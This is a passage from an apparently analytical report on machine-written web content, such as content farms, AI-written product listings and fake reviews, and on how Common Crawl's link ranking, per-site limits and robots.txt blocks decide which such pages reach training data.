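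Some operators buy existing publications instead of starting new ones. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the technology magazine *Futurism*, Dupré and Christian (2026) found that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling outlets, including *Space Daily*, *Silicon Canals* and *VegOut*, and filled them with AI-generated articles under the names of invented experts. According to Ziua News' summary of the investigation, *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), a staff of about a dozen produced many thousands of articles a month. The company claimed 50 million page views a month, and the traffic analysis firm Similarweb estimated an average of 64.7 million visits.

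Most of the traffic seems to have come from Google. In a follow-up, Dupré and Christian reported on 30 September 2026 that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. It had also begun deleting large amounts of content when the reporters first asked questions. Deleting a page does not remove it from existing archive snapshots, so the articles could still end up in training data.

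### Old domains with new text

Many machine-written sites are older than ChatGPT. Of the 2,470 in He and Govindan's search sample, 1,669 (67.6%) had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023.

About a third of the 1,669 sites probably used repurposed domains. The team found that 19.5% had fewer than five archived addresses before ChatGPT and seemed unused or parked (showing only a placeholder page). Another 13.7% had once been active but had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. The figures for other sites were 1.6% and 4.2%, so gaps in the archive probably do not explain the difference. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com showed a placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries.

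The other two-thirds were existing sites that switched to machine-written text. Where enough pages survived for a comparison, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of pages from after it. The switch usually came with faster publishing. Among sites with a steady record of captures, the Internet Archive collected a median of 2.3 times as many new addresses after ChatGPT as before, while the number for other sites fell to 0.7 times its earlier level.

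Partial switches to machine writing may be more widespread. In the crawl sample, the team compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites and found a clear shift towards machine-like scores on 14.0% of them. When they shuffled the page dates at random, only about 1% showed the same pattern. Many of the sites that shifted still have too much human writing for DeGenTWeb to count them as machine-written, so its totals leave out some of the machine-written text on older sites.

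When a domain is sold, the links to it remain because they are on other people's pages. Suppose a university library linked to the Center for Governmental Studies at CGS.org in 2003. That link points to the same address, whoever owns it, until someone at the library removes it. A score such as PageRank counts links to a domain regardless of whether its owner has changed, so the buyer gets the standing the previous owner earned unless a search engine detects the change and discounts the old links. A site also keeps its links if the same owner switches to machine-written text.

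Any links that repurposed domains have kept could also bring their machine-written pages into training data sooner, because Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked addresses. He and Govindan did not measure how many links the domains had kept, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### NewsGuard's count

NewsGuard keeps the longest-running count of machine-written news sites. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) reported the first 49 in May 2023. NewsGuard's analysts searched the web for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "as an AI language model", and then checked articles with the detector GPTZero. All 49 sites had published at least one such phrase. Many rewrote other outlets' reporting and were full of advertisements, but most did not spread misinformation.

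The count had reached 614 by December 2023, according to *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026), a column in the Spanish newspaper La Región. In March 2026 NewsGuard reported 3,006 sites in 16 languages, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. The total includes 358 sites that NewsGuard links to a pro-Russian influence operation.

La Región and Jordaan both report a latest count of 3,749, which La Región dates to June 2026. The count rose by 743 in about three months, or roughly 250 a month, somewhat below the rate NewsGuard gave in March.

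These numbers are not directly comparable, because NewsGuard changed how it looks for sites. A search for leftover chatbot phrases misses sites whose owners delete those phrases before posting. NewsGuard now uses Pangram's detector to flag suspicious sites, and its analysts review the results to remove false positives. This method can find sites that never published a leftover phrase, including some that may have been online for years. The doubling in the year to March 2026 therefore probably reflects both real growth and better detection.

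The criteria are not entirely consistent either. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, list four conditions for inclusion:

- AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that human writers or journalists produced it.
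- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard's announcement of the new detection system omits the condition about human oversight. Both documents date from March 2026 and give the same total of 3,006, so it is unclear whether NewsGuard still applies that condition.

Manach's count of 15,000 French sites is about four times NewsGuard's latest total for all 16 languages. The two counts use different definitions and methods, but a gap of that size suggests NewsGuard's list contains only a small part of the machine-written news on the web. The list is better evidence of how the business works than of its size.

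### Newspapers that use AI

Machine-written news also appears in ordinary newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, classifying 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that only some passages appeared AI-written. The 5.2% is therefore the better estimate of the share that a model wrote wholly or mainly.

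Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which makes the detector, but independent evidence roughly supports the estimated share of machine-written articles. An outside test found that the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.08%. At that rate, only about 140 of the some 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. On a test set of 1,000 articles, the rival detector GPTZero matched 78.4% of Pangram's machine-written labels and 98.4% of its human-written ones. If those rates held for the whole sample, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of the articles.

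Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000, but in only 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was over 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1% at Hearst. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%, compared with 4.3% for conflict and war.

A content farm differs from a local paper that automates its weather report in how much of the site a model writes and whether anyone edits the result. The local paper may still employ reporters and editors, and people write most of its articles. Disclosure does little to separate the two, since only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed the use of AI. NewsGuard's condition that human oversight be missing therefore matters most for newspapers that use AI heavily.

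In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of recent opinion articles, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Many of the flagged opinion pieces carried the bylines of prominent guests, including senators, governors and chief executives. These pieces deliberately argue for a position, and their political or commercial lean probably comes from the named author, even where a model supplied some of the wording.

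## Machine-written product listings and fake reviews

Product listings favour the products they describe. Large marketplaces now offer sellers tools that use language models to write listings, and the same kind of model can write fake customer reviews at almost no cost. Sellers have a reason to fake reviews because readers know that listings come from sellers but expect reviews to come from customers.

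### Marketplace writing tools

Amazon offers sellers a tool that drafts listing text from a product image, a brief description or a web address, according to Chain Drug Review's *Amazon launches generative AI tool Enhance My Listing*. In 2025 Amazon added Enhance My Listing for listings that are already online. It suggests new titles, attributes and descriptions using what Amazon learns from customers' shopping behaviour, according to Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI*. The seller can edit, accept or decline each suggestion.

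One gift seller with over a thousand listings told Amazon that he had redone his entire catalogue in hours instead of weeks. A listing first posted in 2019 may therefore contain text a model wrote last year. Such rewriting may have contributed to the recent growth in machine-written text across the crawl.

eBay's tool can start from a photo alone. It generates a title, description, category and suggested price, eBay says, and a bulk version that eBay offers to British sellers turns hundreds of photos into draft listings in one batch. Poshmark, a marketplace for second-hand fashion, has a similar photo-based tool, according to Value Added Resource's *Magical Listing Revisited*.

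These tools can introduce errors unrelated to promotion. Drecksler (2026) describes a test in which the newest version of eBay's tool identified a sea turtle mousepad as a ceramic plaque and then as a refrigerator magnet. The mistake carried over into the title, category and product details. eBay holds sellers responsible for accuracy even when its own software wrote the listing.

Sellers have adopted the tools quickly. Over 200,000 had used Amazon's by June 2024 (Steiner 2024, *Over 200,000 Amazon Sellers Have Used Gen-AI Listing Tools*), and 900,000 had by May 2025. Independent sellers created more than 12 million listings with them during 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sellers Gain Sales and Cut Costs With AI Tools*.

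eBay's figures are much larger. By August 2026 more than 10 million sellers had used its AI features to build over 300 million listings, Drecksler reports. An earlier count in Digital Watch's *eBay uses AI to attract more marketplace sellers* was over 200 million, with about 500,000 more each day. Part of the difference between the companies comes from how they organise their sites. Sellers of the same product on Amazon usually share one product page, while each eBay seller posts a separate listing, often for a single used item. eBay's total is also cumulative, so it includes many listings for items that have already sold.

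These company figures count the listings sellers made with a tool, but not how much of the generated text the sellers kept. They also leave out sellers who used ChatGPT or another outside model, so they don't measure the share of listings that are machine-written. Self-published books are a separate problem, because a model may have written the book, its description on the shop page, or both.

He and Govindan's results suggest that roughly one in nine online shops with their own website and enough English prose was machine-written. This assumes that the breakdown by kind of site holds for both of their samples. The share could be much higher or lower for marketplace listings, because sellers there have a writing tool built into the listing form but often write very little.

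### Spam listings

The marketplace tools mostly help sellers. Spam listings come from sellers who generate product pages in bulk, sometimes without reading them. In early 2024, products appeared on Amazon with a chatbot's refusal message as their title. The sellers had presumably used a program that prompted a model for a product name and automatically posted the output.

Such titles prove that nobody checked the listing. But like the leftover chatbot phrases NewsGuard first searched for, they reveal only the careless cases, so they can't show how common spam listings are.

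Both ordinary and spam listings favour whatever the seller is offering, so much of their praise should cancel out between rival brands. A brand with many more listings than its competitors would still receive more praise in total. The model writing the listings could also slant them all the same way, for example by calling every product "premium" or naming the same well-known brand in comparisons, but the company figures contain no evidence either way.

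### Fake, machine-written and AI-assisted reviews

A fake review misrepresents who wrote it or what that person experienced, whether or not a model wrote the text. Fake and machine-written reviews therefore overlap only in part. A hotel owner's cousin who writes a glowing review of a stay that never happened has produced a fake review without using a model. If a guest gives a chatbot notes on a real stay and posts the result, the review is machine-written but genuine. If another guest writes the review and uses AI only to correct the grammar, it is neither fake nor machine-written.

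NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* quotes Becky Foley, the travel site's head of trust and safety, as saying that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing. Tripadvisor removes such reviews anyway to avoid what she called a "sea of sameness". The company has an interest in showing that its reviews are trustworthy, and the article gives no figures to support her claim.

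The difference matters for slant because a genuine buyer's opinion is still the buyer's own when a model words it. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) treats such reviews as matching the user's star rating while also showing generic language-model patterns. Many reviews like these would make the writing more uniform without necessarily favouring any product, whereas many fake reviews ordered by one seller would favour that seller's product even if each sounded different.

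Press coverage sometimes confuses AI-generated reviews with fake ones. Journal of Cyber Policy's *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024) carries a press release about a study by Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI-text detector. According to the release, 31.5% of the reviews were likely AI-generated, which is a different claim from the headline's.

### What detectors find

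Pangram, the company whose detectors appear in several of the web studies above, collected 30,000 Amazon reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products in ten categories. Its own detector flagged 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-generated with high confidence (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). The share was 5.2% for baby products, 5% for beauty and 1.7% for gardening.

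The flagged reviews were more positive than the rest. About 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written reviews, and 10% gave one star, compared with 22%. Because so few reviews were flagged, they raise the five-star share of the whole sample by less than half a percentage point.

The higher ratings could come from sellers praising their own goods, but satisfied buyers may also be more willing to let a model write for them, or a model may make a lukewarm opinion sound warmer. Of the flagged reviews, 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Spero takes this as a sign that the badge is unreliable, but the figure would also be high if most of these reviewers were real customers. He gives no comparable figure for human-written reviews, and he accepts that some of the flagged ones probably came from well-meaning buyers.

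Pangram's sample is also unusual because best-sellers attract more attention than most products and Amazon chooses which reviews appear on the front page. The detector may also have missed machine writing in short reviews. The 3% figure therefore best describes prominent reviews of popular products in mid-2025.

The 31.5% from Originality.ai is about ten times as high. The two companies used different detectors on different reviews, so the true share remains largely unsettled. In a separate study, *AI Content in Amazon Reviews*, Originality.ai found that AI-generated reviews had increased by about 400% since the launch of ChatGPT, and that extreme ratings were 1.3 times as likely to be AI-generated. A 400% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 5% to 25%. The study's page gives two sample sizes, almost 2,000 reviews in one place and 26,000 in another. Both companies profit when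 people worry about AI-generated text, so independent research would carry more weight.

The independent study *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) concludes that neither people nor machines can distinguish model-written fake product reviews from real ones. The researchers studied how customers write and turned their findings into instructions for a model. They told it that brief feedback was acceptable, encouraged colloquial language and asked for more errors in two-star and three-star reviews. A seller could do the same, so a detector that catches cruder fakes may miss the resulting reviews.

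### Evidence without a detector

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, avoided the problem by looking for changes in reviews just after AI became cheaper or better. They collected 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, covering 136,750 companies on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. They identified ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a cheaper or more efficient model, and compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after. About 2.8 million of the reviews fell within those periods.

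The researchers compared Trustpilot's verified reviews, which the site links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with its unverified ones. They assumed that fake and machine-written reviews would mostly be unverified. If both groups changed in the same way after an announcement, the cause was probably something general, such as a holiday, but if only the unverified reviews changed, AI was a more likely cause. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other.

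Unverified reviews became slightly more negative. Relative to verified reviews, their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points (about one more in every 300 reviews), and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the effect, which was strongest for companies with very many or very few reviews.

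Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors more than to praise themselves. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may instead remove fake praise more effectively than fake criticism, leaving more of the criticism to be counted. Angry customers may also have used the new models to write complaints they would not otherwise have posted. The ratings data do not show whether a review came from a rival or a real customer, and the study does not estimate how many reviews are machine-written.

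The result seems to conflict with Pangram's finding that AI-generated reviews are more positive. But Pangram compared reviews of best-selling products at one point in time, while Lerman and colleagues measured a small change in reviews of businesses. An earlier study by Gambetti and Han, which Lerman and colleagues summarise, also found higher ratings in AI-generated reviews. The evidence supports a lean towards praise in some places and towards criticism in others, but not an overall lean in either direction.

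### What platforms remove

Review platforms report much larger numbers than the detection studies do, but the platforms' counts cover suspected fakes whether a person or a model wrote them. The latest figures come from Amazon, Tripadvisor (2025) and Trustpilot (2026). Tripadvisor reports every two years.

| Platform | Year | Fake reviews blocked or removed | Share of submitted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
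| Amazon | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | Unknown |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million | 8.7% |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | 11% |

For 2024, Amazon had given a more exact figure of over 275 million. Positive reviews from owners, employees or others connected to a business made up 54% of the fraud Tripadvisor found. Paid reviews, including those from organised review farms, made up only 4.8%, according to NBC DFW.

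Counts of machine-written reviews are much smaller. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 of them in 2024, or about 0.7% of submissions. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, filtered nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Yelp Escalates Content Moderation Amid AI, Scam Surge*. Detectors miss some machine-written reviews, so the actual number submitted to each site could be much higher.

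A removal count doesn't show how many fake reviews remain, because that depends on the share of fakes the platform catches. Only the reviews that stay up can still influence readers or later crawls. Suppose all 7.8 million reviews Trustpilot removed in 2025 were fake. If it caught 90% of all fakes, about 870,000 stayed up, or 1.4% of the reviews left on the site from that year. If it caught only half, 7.8 million stayed up, or 12.5%.

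A rising count of fake reviews is just as hard to interpret. Trustpilot removed 73% more fake reviews in 2025 than in 2024, although submissions grew by only 14%. Trustpilot attributes the increase to growth and better detection, but in its annual results it also reported a higher volume of fake reviews "with the advent of AI". Tripadvisor's count more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Foley told NBC DFW that this did not mean there were twice as many fakes, because the company had improved its detection and become stricter about reviews written in return for rewards.

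Investigators find suspicious reviews that platforms have missed. The British consumer organisation Which? traced a reviewer who had posted fake reviews to a business with a score of 4.9 on Trustpilot. People who had reviewed no other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot was already displaying a warning about the business, and it removed suspected fakes after Which? got in touch. Such cases show that some fakes survive moderation, but not how common the problem is, because investigators choose cases that look suspicious.

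### The law on fake reviews

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned fake reviews in the United States since 21 October 2024. Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* explains that the rule covers reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also bans rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC sent warning letters to nearly a dozen companies in December 2025, and in October 2026 it sued Digital Forensics Corporation, partly under the rule, for allegedly creating and buying fake reviews. That same month it also sued GovAssist over fabricated reviews, but under an older law. The Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) notes that the GovAssist complaint does not identify who wrote or bought the reviews, which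 the rule would require.

The United Kingdom has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews and the hiding of negative reviews since 6 April 2025. Businesses must also take reasonable steps to keep fake reviews off their platforms, according to Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover without going to court. It checked more than 100 businesses' websites in 2025 and found that over half might be breaking the rules. In March 2026 it opened investigations into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists, but had not concluded at that stage that any of them had broken the law. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that by October 2026 the CMA had settled seven of its 20 consumer cases and imposed fines of over £11.8 million. These totals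 include cases unrelated to reviews.

Neither regime makes a review's legality depend on whether a model wrote it. The FTC's rule concerns false claims about the reviewer or the experience, so a real customer who uses a model to describe a real purchase accurately would not break it. Spero's statement that AI-generated reviews are illegal under US federal law is therefore too broad. Recent cases also mostly allege that people wrote or posted the reviews. Digital Forensics, for example, allegedly had employees post reviews and paid others, including rideshare drivers, to write them. These laws may reduce the number of fake reviews, but they give honest customers no reason to stop using AI to write reviews.

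### Short texts in large numbers

Reviews are so short that all 398 million submitted to Trustpilot by the end of 2025 would equal only about 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The average review in Lerman and colleagues' Trustpilot sample has 33 words. At that length, the 398 million reviews would total about 13 billion words, or perhaps 17 billion tokens. If 3% of the reviews were machine-written, as in Pangram's Amazon sample, they would account for about 0.5 billion of those tokens.

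Listings could supply more text than reviews. If each of the 300 million listings made with eBay's tools had a 100-word description, they would total 30 billion words, more than twice as many as all the Trustpilot reviews. The 100-word figure is an assumption, but Value Added Resource's *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business* reports that sellers often complain that the tool writes too much. A listing that once had a single line may now have several paragraphs.

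Much of that text is probably repetitive. Listings on the same marketplace have the same fields in the same order, and many sellers offer identical goods. Value Added Resource notes that eBay's tool doesn't let sellers specify the length, tone or emphasis of a description. Two sellers who photograph the same model of air fryer may therefore post similar descriptions unless they edit them. This repetition makes listings a likely target for deduplication.

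Evidence of repetition in reviews is weaker. Lerman and colleagues expected reviews of each company to become more similar in meaning after new AI releases, but they found no statistically significant change. There may have been too few machine-written reviews to shift the average, or their writers may have prompted for variety, as *Hidden Persuaders* did.

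## Which of these pages crawlers collect

Common Crawl leaves out most of the web addresses it finds. An average monthly crawl in the early 2020s stored about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the organisation's crawl engineer. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), a study based on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, reports that the organisation denies that its archive is the whole web or even a representative sample. Which pages get in depends mainly on links, limits on each site, and what site owners allow.

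### From links to a list of addresses

Common Crawl first maps the links between domains, using three monthly crawls at a time. The map for May to July 2026 has 118.0 million domains and 2.8 billion links, according to Common Crawl. It then gives every domain a score called harmonic centrality:

**Harmonic centrality = the sum of 1 / distance over all other domains**

The distance between two domains is the number of links on the shortest path from one to the other. If 50 domains link directly to a site and another 1,000 reach it in two links, the site scores 50 + 1,000 × ½ = 550.

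A link from a well-connected site raises a site's score far more than a link from an obscure one. If a million domains link to a hub, a link from that hub brings a new site within two steps of all of them and adds about 500,000 to its score. An operator who instead sets up 1,000 sites that link to the new site and have no other links adds only 1,000. Common Crawl considers this score harder to manipulate than PageRank, which networks of spam pages can inflate.

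The ranking sets how many addresses the crawler may take from each domain. In *URL seeds?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Nagel told Allison (2024) that this approach was still in use, with minor changes to weights and thresholds. His slides give the limits for 2022. In this table, a host is one full site name, such as shop.example.com, and a domain can contain many hosts.

| Rank of the domain | Addresses per domain | Addresses per host | Subdomains |
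|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 35 million | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Below 64 million, or not seen before | 1,000 | 800 | 6 |

Domains between these two groups get limits on a logarithmic scale.

The crawler draws candidate addresses from three sources. In Nagel's account, about 4 billion came from links in the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from 20 million sitemaps, files in which site owners list their own pages. A one-day crawl starting from 40 million home pages added about 1.5 billion new links. According to another mailing-list thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, the crawler sorts the candidates by score and skips the rest of a site once that site reaches its limit. The resulting list had 4 billion addresses, of which the crawler fetched 3 billion, from 35 million domains. The average was about 86 pages per domain, so most sites don't get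 close to their limit.

Many of those pages were already in the archive. In *Question about the process of crawling*, Nagel told Kim (2023) that about 60% of captures in May 2023 were repeat visits. If that share still holds, the September 2026 snapshot contains roughly 870 million pages that Common Crawl had not collected before. The crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change. Common Crawl (2026) says this leaves more room for new pages and pages that change often.

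This schedule may favour automated sites. If an owner has a model refresh "The ten best air fryers" every month, the crawler may return to that page more often than to a finished article from 2015. Each visit can add another copy to a corpus such as FineWeb, which removes duplicates only within each snapshot.

### Large marketplaces and small sites

The per-host limit is severe for marketplaces. If all 300 million listings built with eBay's AI features were on one host, the 2022 limit would admit at most 150,000 of them, or 0.05%, to a snapshot. eBay has several national sites, but even ten hosts with 150,000 listings each would supply 0.5%. A listing for a single used item may also disappear before the crawler reaches it. Review sites lose less text to the limit when they put many reviews on one page.

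Content farms can get around the limits by using many domains. The 18 sites that He and Govindan traced to one AdSense account hold over 290,000 posts. If all 18 ranked in the bottom group and each used one host, the crawler could take up to 800 posts from each, or 14,400 in total, compared with only 800 if all the posts were on a single bottom-ranked host. The operators probably split their posts across sites to attract search traffic, but doing so also lets more pages enter the archive.

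A plumber's site with ten pages fits within any of these limits. Visokay and colleagues found a median of only 9 to 28 pages per domain in the two tiers that other sites link to least, where machine-written text is most common. The crawler may skip such a small site in a given month, but when it does visit, the limits don't exclude any of the site's pages. The limits therefore shift the archive away from marketplace listings and towards the many small sites that publish guides, articles and descriptions of services.

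Machine-written pages can also enter a crawl through free blogging platforms. All blogs on a platform share its rank, so the owner of a machine-written blog doesn't need to attract links to a new domain. In 2021, Blogger's domain, blogspot.com, ranked 24th and had about 5.2 million known subdomains, according to figures in Nagel's slides. Under the 2022 limits, at most about one in ten of those subdomains could enter a single snapshot.

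### Inherited links and spam

Common Crawl puts domains it has not seen before in the bottom group, so a repurposed domain that has kept its old links can start with a higher limit than a new one. A buyer can check a domain's rank in advance, because Common Crawl publishes its rankings and offers a lookup tool.

In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, Burns (2026) presents a free Common Crawl guide for people who optimise sites for search engines and chatbots. It explains how harmonic centrality sets crawl priority and how to check whether crawlers can reach a site. Burns overstates the case in writing that "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model," since some developers run their own crawlers. But the guide gives agencies paid to get brands into chatbot answers a practical reason to improve their clients' links and crawler access.

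Common Crawl tries to limit spam. In October 2017 its crawler ran into a cluster of linked spam sites and collected 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, 1.5% of that crawl. Nagel writes that the organisation responded by capping subdomains and looking for low-ranking domains with unusually many outgoing links or subdomains. This method detects suspicious link patterns, not poor or biased text. It might catch the 32 sites built to host paid links, if each has enough of them, but it would miss a recipe farm with an ordinary site structure.

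Even text designed to waste a crawler's time gets into the archive. Some site owners deploy tarpits, programs that answer crawlers with endless generated pages, or services that feed them deliberately false text. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three such deployments disclosed on Reddit. The limits per site may be one reason this number is small for sources that can generate pages endlessly.

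### Text that Common Crawl misses

Many web pages arrive almost empty, and a script in the reader's browser then fetches the text. According to Search Engine Journal, Common Crawl's crawler never runs these scripts, so its archive holds only the HTML that the server first sent.

He and Govindan give this as one reason why many archived pages have little text. In their Common Crawl sample, 35% of English pages had at least 200 tokens of main text. The share was 59% in their search sample, which they collected mostly by loading pages in a browser. Scripts can't explain the whole difference, because pages that rank in search results probably have more text to begin with.

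Reviews are especially likely to be lost this way. Online shops often load them separately from the product description, sometimes through another company's review software, and may show more only when a reader clicks a button. The archive may then hold a product's description and average rating but few or none of its reviews. Site owners can also exclude comments on purpose. In an example from Nagel's slides, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* tells crawlers to skip its comment threads.

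A crawler blocked by a marketplace can still collect copies of its text from other sites. An affiliate site may reproduce a manufacturer's description or quote several customer reviews, and a price comparison site may repeat a listing's title and specifications. The quoted reviews may also be more slanted than the original set, because an affiliate has a reason to choose favourable ones.

### robots.txt and network-level blocks

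A site's robots.txt file lists the crawlers its owner wants to restrict and the parts of the site they should avoid. An owner can refuse Common Crawl by naming its crawler, CCBot, and disallowing every address. The file is only a request, but CCBot follows it. Blocking at the network level is stricter because the server, or a security service in front of it, does not send the crawler the page. Either method stops only future visits. Common Crawl treats its archive files as unchangeable once written, so pages it collected before a block generally remain in older snapshots.

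Restrictions on crawlers spread quickly after ChatGPT's release. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 websites and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. The audit did not show whether reliable and unreliable sites differed in how they restricted crawlers.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources for accuracy and political bias. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler. The study counts CCBot as an AI crawler because AI companies often use its data. Archived robots.txt files show that the gap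 grew over time for CCBot.

| Date | Reputable sites disallowing CCBot | Misinformation sites disallowing CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Popularity does not seem to explain the difference. The two groups behaved similarly among the 10,000 most visited sites but diverged among less popular ones. The reputable publishers also kept their robots.txt files up to date. In July 2024, a month after news reports that Perplexity's crawler had ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites went from allowing the crawler partial access to disallowing it completely.

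Sites can also block crawlers at the network level. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page while identifying their program as ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. About 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites refused the request. When the team used Anthropic-AI, another crawler name associated with the company, 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites refused. Many misinformation sites that place no restrictions in robots.txt therefore refuse some crawlers anyway. The team did not run this test for CCBot.

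#### Does blocking raise the share of unreliable news?

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that the gap in robots.txt rules could expose models to a higher proportion of false and biased text. They did not examine any training data, but their blocking rates can be used for a rough estimate. Suppose that, without blocking, misinformation sites would supply 10% of the news text in a crawl and reputable sites 90%. If each group lost the same share of its text as the share of its sites that disallowed CCBot in May 2025, misinformation sites would supply 17% of the remaining news text.

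Including network-level blocks widens the range but doesn't reverse the result. For ClaudeBot, robots.txt rules and network-level blocks together would raise the same 10% to between 12% and 20%, depending on how many sites use both. The claim is therefore plausible for new news text, although the increase is much smaller than the gap in robots.txt rules suggests.

Several things could change the size of the effect in a real corpus. The study counts sites, not articles, and a few large publishers may supply much of the reputable text. Older snapshots still contain articles from before the blocks, so a corpus that goes back to 2013 should change less than one built from recent crawls. Misinformation sites are also not the same as machine-written sites, since people write many misleading articles and many content farms publish bland, harmless ones.

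#### Content farms and marketplaces

The rates for news publishers can't simply be applied to content farms. A farm's owner may never edit robots.txt, as seems common among misinformation sites, but the default settings of a hosting or security service can still block crawlers. In *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, a marketing agency's article, Fernandez (2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of sites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. Cloudflare's service for managing robots.txt files has reached another 3.8 million domains. Burns says such default settings now silently block crawlers that collect training data.

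These defaults could affect intended and unintended slant differently. An owner who cares only about advertising income has little reason to turn the block off, so new content farms on Cloudflare may drop out of later crawls. A company that wants chatbots to mention its products does have a reason to turn it off. If many owners behave this way, the newer pages that remain will come disproportionately from people who want to influence models. This is an inference from the owners' incentives. The default would also often not apply to older domains that switched to machine writing.

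A few companies control crawlers' access to marketplaces and large review sites. Amazon or Tripadvisor can exclude an entire category of pages with one rule in its robots.txt file, whereas access to machine-written news depends on thousands of separate site owners. The amount of listing and review text in the archive could therefore change abruptly from one snapshot to the next. A marketplace can also allow crawling of product pages but not review pages, or admit a search engine's crawler but not CCBot.

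### Other ways into training data

Some developers do not depend on Common Crawl. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, according to Baack, and can choose pages by different rules. A crawler that runs scripts could collect reviews missing from Common Crawl, and one without a limit of 150,000 addresses per host could collect far more listings from a marketplace.

Site owners can also disallow these crawlers in their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 52.5% of reputable news sites disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot by May 2025, compared with 4.8% of misinformation sites. They cite earlier research in which major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt rules, but also a study that found only moderate compliance, partly because some programs falsely identified themselves as well-known crawlers.

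Licences let a developer obtain text that its crawler can't reach or may not use. In 2024, Reddit agreed to supply Google and OpenAI with its users' posts. Those posts include product recommendations and complaints, so a licence can bring opinions about products into training data even when the site blocks public crawlers. If a review platform made a similar agreement, the developer would receive the reviews that moderators had left up, including those a crawler would miss because of scripts or crawl limits.

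Marketplaces can also train models on their own text. Amazon has said it trained its shopping assistant, Rufus, on its product catalogue and customer reviews, along with information from the web. Amazon doesn't need a crawler to collect those listings and reviews, and it can include hidden attributes or old reviews that shoppers never see. Any slant in this text could therefore affect a marketplace's own assistant much more than a general model trained on public web pages.

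## What text extraction and deduplication remove

Extraction and deduplication affect the four routes differently, because product pages are harder to extract than articles and pasted descriptions are easier to recognise than reworded ones.

### How an extractor finds the main text

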